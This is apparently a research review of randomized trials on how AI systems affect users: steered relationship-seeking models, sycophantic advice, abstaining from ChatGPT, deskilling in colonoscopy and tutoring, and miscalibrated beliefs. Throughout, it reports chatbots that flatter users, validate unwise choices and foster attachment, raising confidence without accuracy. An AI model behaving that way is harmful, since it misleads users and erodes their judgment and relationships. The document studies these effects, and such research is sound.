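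An AI grader scored relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, such as being spoken to like a close friend, the prompted models shifted by about four points and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

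A participant who gets a cold model to act warm is no longer receiving the treatment he was assigned. If 30% of the people in the cold arm did this fully, the measured difference between the arms would be only 70% of the real one. The test used λ = ±1.5, though, which is stronger than any dose in the trial, so the models in the trial may have been easier to redirect. The unsteered model (λ = 0) was about as easy to redirect as the prompted models, so the main analysis compares positive doses with negative ones.

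Steering can also damage a model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompts at producing personality traits, but average relevance to the user's question fell to 44 out of 100, against about 80 with prompts, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. Participants might dislike such a model simply because its answers were off topic. Newer methods seem to do better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that the best method of steering at every layer expressed the requested traits more strongly than prompting did in most of the models tested, while keeping the text coherent. *Persona Dosing* (2026) describes controllers that aim for a requested intensity of a trait such as sycophancy. When asked whether modern architecture lacks charm, one model called the question nuanced at a lower requested intensity and answered "Oh, absolutely!" at a higher one. Such controllers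 would let researchers assign different degrees of sycophancy, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had one sycophantic version.

### Verifying the difference

Before their main trials, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people read and hold conversations at different doses and rate them on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The ratings rose steadily with λ, and people noticed no significant loss of coherence. At the doses used in the main trials, most scores on 12 standard benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics and coding stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. Researchers who find a faulty version only after a trial lose the whole trial rather than a few days. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their versions beforehand, then had an AI model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants at the end how far their chatbot had validated or challenged them.

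Even with these checks, each trial probably varied more than one thing. On a sycophancy benchmark, the steered model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so people with a warmer model probably got a more agreeable one too. Agreement may also make a model seem warmer. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users felt more emotionally supported by sycophantic AI than by neutral AI (an effect size of 0.54), although the instructions on tone were the same.

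These trials can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement. That doesn't matter to a developer about to release a warmer model, since users will get both. But if the developer wants to keep the warmth and remove the harm, it needs to know which trait to change. Finding out would take a trial with four arms: warm and agreeing, warm and neutral, cool and agreeing, and cool and neutral.

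### The choice of control

A neutral-AI control and a no-AI control answer different questions. Comparing sycophantic AI with neutral AI estimates what the sycophancy does, since both groups spend the same time typing about the same sort of problem. Comparing it with no AI estimates what the whole activity does, including the time it takes and the effect of thinking about one's problems several times a week. The two are linked:

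effect of sycophantic AI against no AI = effect of sycophantic AI against neutral AI + effect of neutral AI against no AI

Sycophantic AI can be worse for people than neutral AI and still leave them better off than having neither. A developer choosing between two models needs to know the difference between their effects, while someone deciding whether to give a chatbot to lonely students needs to know its effect compared with no chatbot.

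A no-AI group also needs a daily task, so that the trial can separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having a task. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its control group word games. The two groups put in nearly equal effort, each doing their task for at least ten minutes on about 6.6 days a week for three weeks. The trial found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two.

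A trial's result can depend heavily on what the comparison group does. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial that assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the journal group, a reader might have taken the gap between the other two groups as a sign that the chatbot did harm. The students who texted a person showed that such an easy activity could help, which a comparison of only the chatbot and the journal would not have revealed.

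Neutral AI is also an artificial baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove affirmation to create it, so their two versions may differ more than two successive releases of a commercial model would. A developer would do better to add an arm with the model its customers already use. Kirk and colleagues' unsteered version was close to this. They also placed commercial models on their scale and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28.

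### Fixed or free use, and when to measure

Researchers can fix how much participants use the model or leave it up to them. Kirk and colleagues fixed it at one short conversation each weekday, and Ibrahim and colleagues at 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns. When everyone gets about the same exposure, researchers can attribute differences between the arms to the model's behaviour. But some harms come from how much people use the model. If the main effect of a flattering model is that people spend two hours a day with it instead of twenty minutes, a trial that holds everyone to ten minutes will miss it. Fang and colleagues set only a minimum, which lets researchers measure use as an outcome.

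Researchers should measure an outcome about as often as they expect it to change. Kirk and colleagues asked people after every conversation how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was, and once a week how attached they felt. They used validated scales of loneliness, depression, anxiety and wellbeing only before and after the month-long study. Measuring at the start lets researchers adjust for existing differences between people, which makes the estimated effect more precise. Repeating the measurement during the study shows whether the difference between groups is growing or shrinking.

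They also wanted a measure that did not rely on people describing their own feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent a little of their own time unpaid.

### More use, worse outcomes

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, one of the two voices was neutral and the other more engaging. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions did not significantly affect any of these, although a trial of this size could have missed small effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse whichever condition they were in.

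Comparing heavy users across conditions can mislead, because the study randomly assigned only what people talked about and by what means, not how much they used the chatbot. An earlier summary from MIT Media Lab made a similar comparison, reporting that impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. But impersonal conversations may bore most people, so that only those already attached to chatbots keep them up for an hour. The heavy users in that arm would then be more dependent than heavy users elsewhere, even if the type of conversation had no effect on anyone.

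MIT Media Lab also reports that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in relationships were more likely to do badly. They may both use a chatbot more and find it harder to go without it.

To estimate the effect of the amount of use, researchers would have to randomize it, for example by asking a random half of participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for an hour. Many would ignore the request, but researchers could still estimate the effect by dividing the difference in loneliness between the two groups by the difference in their average use. If the group asked for an hour averaged 20 more minutes a day and scored 0.02 standard deviations higher on loneliness, the estimated effect would be 0.02 / 20, or 0.001 standard deviations for each extra daily minute among the people who responded to the request. This assumes that the request affects loneliness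 only by changing how much people use the chatbot.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an activity gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do. Kirk and colleagues used the distinction to look for early signs of dependence on AI. They also separated dose (how relationship-seeking the model was) from exposure (how often a person talked to it).

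As expected, people found warm, relationship-seeking models more engaging than cold, relationship-avoiding ones at first, by 11 points on a scale of 0 to 100 in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so people tiring of the warm models, which Kirk and colleagues emphasize, explains slightly less than half of the change. Ratings from a first conversation therefore overstated how much people would prefer the warmer model a month later, which matters to developers who train on such ratings. People never found the warm models significantly more helpful.

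The evidence on wanting is more mixed. People with relationship-seeking models felt sadder when the week's conversations ended and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points on average. Sadness at parting grew over the month in every arm, and slightly faster with the warmer models, though the difference in growth only just reached statistical significance. Most of the growth came in the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which described a bigger loss in week four because the conversations were ending for good. Some of the apparent growth in attachment may therefore come from this change in the statement's meaning.

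At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models but also raised for the coldest, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye can evidently reflect politeness or curiosity as well as attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this gap.

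Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 45%, both rose. For 23%, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, the pattern the researchers associate with dependency. Relationship-seeking models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Relationship-seeking models combined with emotional topics produced one additional case for every 11 people, compared with relationship-avoiding models combined with politics. The classification doesn't distinguish a very small decline from a steep one, so the 23% shouldn't be read as the share of users who are becoming dependent.

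### Health and the shape of the dose curve

A month with a relationship-seeking model did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health compared with a month with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the interval for social health was −0.02 to 0.10. The intervals are narrow, so any average effect of relationship-seeking behaviour over this period is probably tiny. This comparison can't show whether talking to AI of either kind did people good, because everyone in it talked to AI.

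People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to debate UK policy. Compared with people in the single-conversation study, the debaters had improved, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. Kirk and colleagues read this as a possible missed benefit more than a direct harm. I am cautious about even that interpretation because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

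Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and fell again at λ = 1, where the model may have seemed overbearing. A trial with only the two extreme versions, instead of five doses, would have understated how much a moderately warm model can affect people. This matters because commercial models were already at about λ = 0.28 in 2025 and had been getting warmer since 2023. After a month, people who used relationship-seeking models believed more strongly, by about 5 points out of 100, that AI systems are really conscious, but a single conversation had no such effect.

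### Sycophantic advice and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with either sycophantic or neutral AI. People using sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, an effect size of 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person using sycophantic AI was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. People using sycophantic AI spent no less time with others. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. The gap between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

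Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had preregistered it. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed significantly. Intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people and a tendency to overrate oneself did not. A study with many secondary measures will usually find a few differences by chance, so the satisfaction result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

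The proposed explanation is that being understood so easily by a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. People with neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for people with sycophantic AI. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But how understood people felt was not randomly assigned, and someone having trouble with friends may rate both the friends and an evening out with them lower.

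A separate experiment supports the explanation a little more directly. After one conversation with sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (an effect size of 0.18). The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that the AI had turned users against the people they were quarrelling with. A single sycophantic conversation did not make a further 1,099 people blame the other person more, although twelve such conversations might.

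The trial can't show whether sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than no AI would have. The researchers tracked satisfaction during the three weeks, but the no-AI group answered only the first and last surveys and had no task in between. If people without AI would have averaged 5.7, sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.5, sycophantic AI had no effect and neutral AI raised satisfaction. The recommendation for a developer choosing between the two versions is the same in both cases.

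### Why the results differ

The three trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. None found a clear effect of the assigned behaviour on general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found effects mainly on how people felt about the AI, or about other people in comparison with it. The conversations affect these feelings more directly than they affect loneliness, which also depends on work, family, health and much else that a few minutes of chat can't change in a month.

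The trials also differed in what they varied between arms. Fang and colleagues changed the medium and the topic but left much of the model's attitude to the user unchanged. The other two teams pushed that attitude well away from neutral in a chosen direction. If attitude is what creates attachment, their trials were more likely to detect it. They also had more people in their main comparisons, especially Kirk and colleagues, who could compare about 800 people given warm models with about 800 given cold ones.

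All three trials provide only indirect evidence about dependence, and no participant tried to cut down their AI use and failed. Fang and colleagues asked about dependence most directly and found no significant effect of assignment. Kirk and colleagues found sadness at parting and a wish for more, which can precede dependence but can also follow any activity people enjoyed, such as an evening class. Ibrahim and colleagues found a shift towards AI advice, which would count as dependence if it displaced relationships people wanted to keep, but participants didn't spend less time with others.

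### Assigned conversations and ordinary use

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 84.4% of the active ChatGPT users said they used it most often for productivity. Participants in the trials described here mostly talked about emotions, politics or personal problems because researchers had asked them to. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 16 topics in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Choosing such topics is a sensible way to find out whether validation can do harm, but it probably overstates the average effect on people who mostly ask for help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

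Other features of the trials could make them understate harm. Ten minutes a day is much less time than the heaviest users of companion chatbots spend. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and two thirds of Kirk and colleagues' sample had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. People who seek companionship from AI may respond more strongly, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had more effect on people with weaker social networks. The AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial also forgot each conversation when it ended, whereas many commercial products now remember past conversations. Kirk and colleagues tested memory separately and found it made little difference, though participants clearly noticed it.

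An ordinary user who gets bored with a chatbot can stop using it, but a participant paid £12 an hour has a reason to continue. Payment therefore helps researchers measure how liking changes, because bored participants stay to answer questions. However, attending 20 paid sessions doesn't show that a participant wants to use the model. To measure wanting through behaviour, researchers could end the paid sessions after a month, leave the assigned model available for free, and count how many participants return.

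Another limitation is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are far behind current systems, and outside researchers can add steering vectors only to models whose internals they can access. Developers can add them to their own models. A company could steer the model it is about to release and give it to volunteers to use as their everyday assistant, for whatever they normally do.

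## Taking the AI away to see what has changed

The simplest way to find out how AI affects people would be to give it to some people who have never used it and compare them with others who still go without it. Non-users are becoming hard to find, and those who remain may be unusual. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trial of new users measures the effects of adopting AI, while many of the worries are about people who have relied on it for years. Researchers can study these long-term users by taking the AI away.

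In an abstention trial, researchers randomly assign some existing users to stop using AI for a set time and compare them with users who carry on. These trials suit outcomes such as loneliness. For skills, researchers test unaided performance. People work or study with AI for a while, then do a task without it, and researchers compare their results with those of people who never had the AI.

Stopping AI use does not simply reverse the effect of starting. Suppose a man used to ask his neighbour about household repairs, switched to a chatbot three years ago, and has since lost touch with the neighbour. Two weeks without the chatbot probably won't restore the friendship, so an abstention trial would understate the chatbot's effect on his social life. A programmer who has organized her working day around an assistant might have a miserable two weeks without it, even if adopting it did her no harm.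 In her case the trial would overstate the harm of AI, or mistake the difficulty of changing habits for a benefit of AI.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses in Chrome, every participant's main browser. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone. Participants could have used a rival assistant on a phone without being detected, though the researchers also asked them whether they had cheated.

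The comparison group also gave up AI, but only for a day, so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. This makes it less likely that only one group gives the answers it thinks the researchers want, but doesn't rule it out, because people know whether they have been without AI for a day or two weeks.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Two weeks after the abstention ended, the difference was 0.16, but it may not have grown, because the two estimates' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Estimated from the published p-values, the intervals run from about −0.19 to −0.01 for the earlier figure and from about −0.30 to −0.03 for the later one, which is based on fewer people.

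People who gave up AI for two weeks also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). In daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the one-day group, and the gap widened over time. The gap in time spent socializing also widened, but its average over the whole period was not statistically significant. Working hours did not change detectably.

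The trial found no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing, during the two weeks or afterwards. Feeling less lonely would normally be expected to make people a little happier, but a 0.10 improvement in loneliness might raise mood by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, which this trial could easily have missed.

Differences in competence (feeling capable) and autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own choice) appeared only at the follow-up survey, when the two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these feelings may take longer to develop. But participants were free to use AI again by then, so they may have felt capable because they had managed without it or because they had it back. The differences may also have changed very little between surveys, even though they were significant only at the follow-up.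 Repeating the trial and asking participants about competence every week for two months could settle some of this.

At the follow-up, the two-week group reported less AI use than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time, so it's unclear whether reduced use explains the lasting fall in loneliness. Two weeks may have been enough to revive some habits of asking friends for help, which then continued alongside AI use.

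The trial also provides some behavioural evidence on dependence. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 49 had broken the rule at least once, despite a bonus for keeping it. Some may have found it hard to stop, while others may have had a deadline. To know why people broke the rule, researchers would need to ask them at the time.

### How a tool for work could make people lonelier

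Only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so people replacing friends with an AI companion can't be the main explanation for the result. Zhao and colleagues propose that AI removes small reasons to contact other people, such as needing a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague.

In written answers about how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of participants mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change. The share who asked other people for help could be higher, since the question wasn't specifically about that.

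When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Their reported daily use of AI made no difference. If each minute with AI replaced a minute of company, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That is plausible, but early adopters differ from later ones in other ways, and people often estimate their daily use poorly.

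### What a test without AI compares

A drop in performance when the AI is removed can greatly overstate any change in the person's skill. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its new managers an assistant for six months, then asks all of them to handle the same staff requests. Managers who had the assistant score 80 with it and 60 without it. Managers who never had it score 66. The first group's score falls by 20 points when the assistant is removed, but only 6 of those points, the gap between 60 and 66, reflect a difference in the managers themselves. The other 14 reflect the loss of the assistant's help.

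Even the 6 points may reflect slower learning rather than lost skill. If everyone would have scored 55 on their first day, both groups have improved, but the managers with the assistant have improved less. Most of the randomized evidence is about slower learning. Evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already had is much more limited.

### Learning with an assistant

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial in mathematics classes. According to PsyPost, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with prompts designed to protect learning. The rest had no AI.

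Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Base raised students' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127% while they had access. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well. The percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If those students averaged 30 out of 100 each time, GPT Base users would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 afterwards, and GPT Tutor users about 68 and then 30. Anyone looking only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were helping students learn mathematics.

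Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Surveying them on whether the tool had helped would therefore have produced the wrong answer.

In Shen and Tamkin's randomized trial, programmers who learned a new library with AI scored lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. The group without AI also reported learning more, which matched the quiz results. The groups differed most on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how. This gap is worrying because much of supervising an AI that writes code is finding errors.

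The quiz came right after a single task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. The researchers also paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a reason to paste in answers. The same programmers might use an assistant more thoughtfully if they expected to work with the library for a year.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of their test. In their first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, including on the quiz. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, which showed that participants there followed the rules. In any such study, if a quarter of each group uses AI undetected on the final test and gets nearly everything right, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by about a quarter,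 and a real loss may no longer be detectable.

### Experts who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious tissue on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations on days when they worked without AI (a difference of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

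A larger trial randomly switched the AI on or off by date, but nobody randomly chose which doctors would be exposed to it, so this study compares an earlier period with a later one. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but the waiting-list patients could have differed in ways the records don't show.

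If the decline is real, some trials of medical AI may have overstated its benefit. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, which would suggest that AI raised detection by about 3 percentage points. But before the AI was introduced, the same doctors had done at least as well as they later did with it. People who normally use AI and go without it for a day are a poor guide to how people perform when they have never had it.

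Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar tool. This trial was not randomized either, since every doctor went through the periods in the same order. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5%, then to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its rate before the tool was introduced.

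Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was a temporary effect of switching between days with AI and days without. Budzyń and colleagues had already suggested that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around every growth may look less carefully on a day without it, then recover after a few weeks of working unaided.

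The Norwegian results could have other explanations. The tool did not improve the experienced doctors' performance while they had it, and the researchers mention irritating alerts and a reluctance to trust software as factors. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last periods, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

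### Tutors that helped and a tutor that did not

AI can also leave people with more skill than they would otherwise have had, and an unaided test can detect this just as well. Randomized trials published in 2026 had mixed results. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI found that an AI tutor improved mathematics scores in Sierra Leone. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to a tutor lowered grades at the University of Maryland. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues found that AI tools built by instructors improved learning.

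| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Final measurement | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | In pairs, during lessons that teachers planned and led | Mathematics test run by an outside organization | +0.26 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Access to a tutor built into the course | Final grade | −0.37 |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | 7,200 university students | Tools that instructors designed for their own classes | Exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper | +0.32 |

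The trials may disagree partly because they measured different things. A final grade can include coursework and participation as well as exams. In Maryland, students with the tutor participated much less in the course's online learning system (by 0.90 standard deviations), so their grades may reflect marks lost for skipped activities as well as less learning. The −0.37 estimate comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was −0.29 and was not statistically significant.

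The drop in participation also suggests a cause. Even a good tutor can leave students worse off if they use it in place of the exercises and discussions that would have taught them the subject. Students had little opportunity to do this in Sierra Leone, where they used the AI during part of a teacher-led mathematics lesson. Teachers introduced the topic, had pairs of students work with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. Li, Bray and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and most instructors in their study required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer.

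The trials also differed in what students without the tutor could use instead. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so almost any competent help could be valuable there. Maryland students had lecturers, and most could presumably use a commercial chatbot, so that trial may have compared one kind of AI with another.

Despite these differences, an AI tutor may not always need to hold back the answer. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor from the start, or with a tutor they could use only after reading by themselves. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The exam rewarded good results, which gave students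 a reason to use the tutor to learn, and this incentive may matter as much as the tutor's rules.

Some students can also gain little even when there is a gain on average. In Sierra Leone, students who started with stronger mathematical skills benefited more, by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. A student of average initial skill gained about 0.26 standard deviations, while a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. At Maryland, the estimated losses were larger among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

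Few of these studies establish how long the effects last. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) made a start by testing more than 6,000 American middle-school students a week after they had practised. The most encouraging sign of a benefit came when the AI was part of a program that required students to master one kind of problem before moving on. That benefit was only marginally significant and was concentrated on material the students had practised.

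### Lost skill, disrupted routine or the novelty of a break

When someone does worse without AI, the simplest explanation is that they have lost a skill or never acquired it, but they may also have lost a routine. A lawyer who has drafted every contract with an AI assistant for two years may spend an hour looking for the firm's templates on her first morning without it, even if her legal judgment is as good as ever. Researchers can distinguish a missing skill from a disrupted routine by testing people several times after taking the AI away. The problem was mostly disruption if the lawyer's work returns to its old standard within a week, but she has probably lost a skill if it is still worse after a month of practice.

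Differences in effort can also be mistaken for differences in skill. People who are used to an AI's help may not try hard on a test without it, especially if nothing depends on the result. Paying both groups for correct answers would reduce this problem, but it would also make the test less like an ordinary working day, when a doctor's inattention can do as much harm as a lack of ability.

In abstention trials, the break itself may change people. Giving up AI for two weeks is unusual, and someone who manages it may feel proud, pay more attention to how they spend their evenings, and call a friend to talk about the experiment. None of this would show that AI had been making them lonely. The widening gap in social contact that Zhao and colleagues observed counts somewhat against this explanation, since novelty usually wears off. But it may not wear off within two weeks, and the study had no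 comparison group that gave up something else.

Adding such a group would be fairly easy. A third of the participants could give up online shopping or video streaming for two weeks while continuing to use AI. They would have the same sense of achievement and perhaps as much free time. If their loneliness fell as much as it did among the people who gave up AI, the benefit would come mostly from taking a break rather than from avoiding AI.

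A developer comparing two models can avoid much of the confusion by withdrawing both. Suppose volunteers are randomly assigned to use model A or model B for three months, and then everyone goes without AI for a week and takes the same tests. Both groups lose their routines and experience the novelty of a break, so these effects largely cancel out, and a difference in unaided skill can be attributed to the model they used. The effects won't cancel completely if one model is harder to give up than the other. The developer can measure this difference in dependence by counting how many people in each group use AI during the week and asking them why.

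## Testing whether users' beliefs have been distorted

Users' beliefs may change because they have learned something, so a change alone doesn't show harm. To tell learning from distortion, researchers have to compare the beliefs with known facts. A system has distorted users' beliefs if it moves those beliefs away from the truth or leaves users more confident than their accuracy justifies.

The basic test is to ask people questions with known answers, and how sure they are of each answer, before they use the system, afterwards, and again some weeks later. Each round needs new questions of equal difficulty so that people can't just repeat their earlier answers. The test also needs a comparison group.

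The questions should include true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a chatbot lowers average belief in false rumours from 50 to 35 on a 100-point scale, but also lowers belief in true reports from 70 to 55. Users have become more sceptical, but they are no better at telling the two apart.

Many opinions can't be judged correct or incorrect, but researchers can still test the factual beliefs behind them. For example, a user's opinion on whether a country should build more prisons depends partly on values, but researchers can check whether the user knows if reoffending has risen.

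### Confidence without knowledge

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a group of landlords answers 100 yes-or-no questions about tenancy law, then uses an assistant for three months. The assistant mentions true points that support whichever view a landlord leans towards and leaves out the exceptions. A second group uses an assistant that gives both sides.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap |
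|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| After the one-sided assistant | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| After the balanced assistant | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is called miscalibration. The one-sided assistant quadrupled it without giving any plainly false answers. A knowledge test alone would have shown no change, and a survey of confidence alone would not have distinguished the two assistants. After this change, a landlord who calls a solicitor whenever she is less than 75% sure no longer calls one, although she is still wrong 40% of the time.

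Researchers can combine accuracy and confidence in a Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. If people state the same confidence c every time and are right a share a of the time,

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The second term, the penalty for miscalibration, rises from 0.0025 to 0.04 with the one-sided assistant, which raises the whole score from 0.2425 to 0.28. In practice, users' confidence varies between questions, so researchers should also check calibration separately for answers given with low, medium and high confidence. Otherwise overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones.

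### Sycophantic advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured both accuracy and certainty. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or to go straight to the decision.

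On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced users' errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. The more sycophantic one raised certainty by 0.17 but reduced errors by only 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the analysis. These differences could be due to chance. On tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic one clearly raised certainty more (0.19, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary one). This is consistent with the worry that sycophancy raises users' confidence without improving their knowledge, but doesn't establish it.

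The ordinary chatbot was also fairly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. A likely explanation is that someone leaning towards a savings account has already thought of the arguments for it, so they learn from the few arguments against it. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect in either direction, so in these tasks the main harm from extra sycophancy was the loss of this benefit.

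Political opinions may be more vulnerable. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one prompted to validate their beliefs or one prompted to challenge them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging one did the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbots had no effect.

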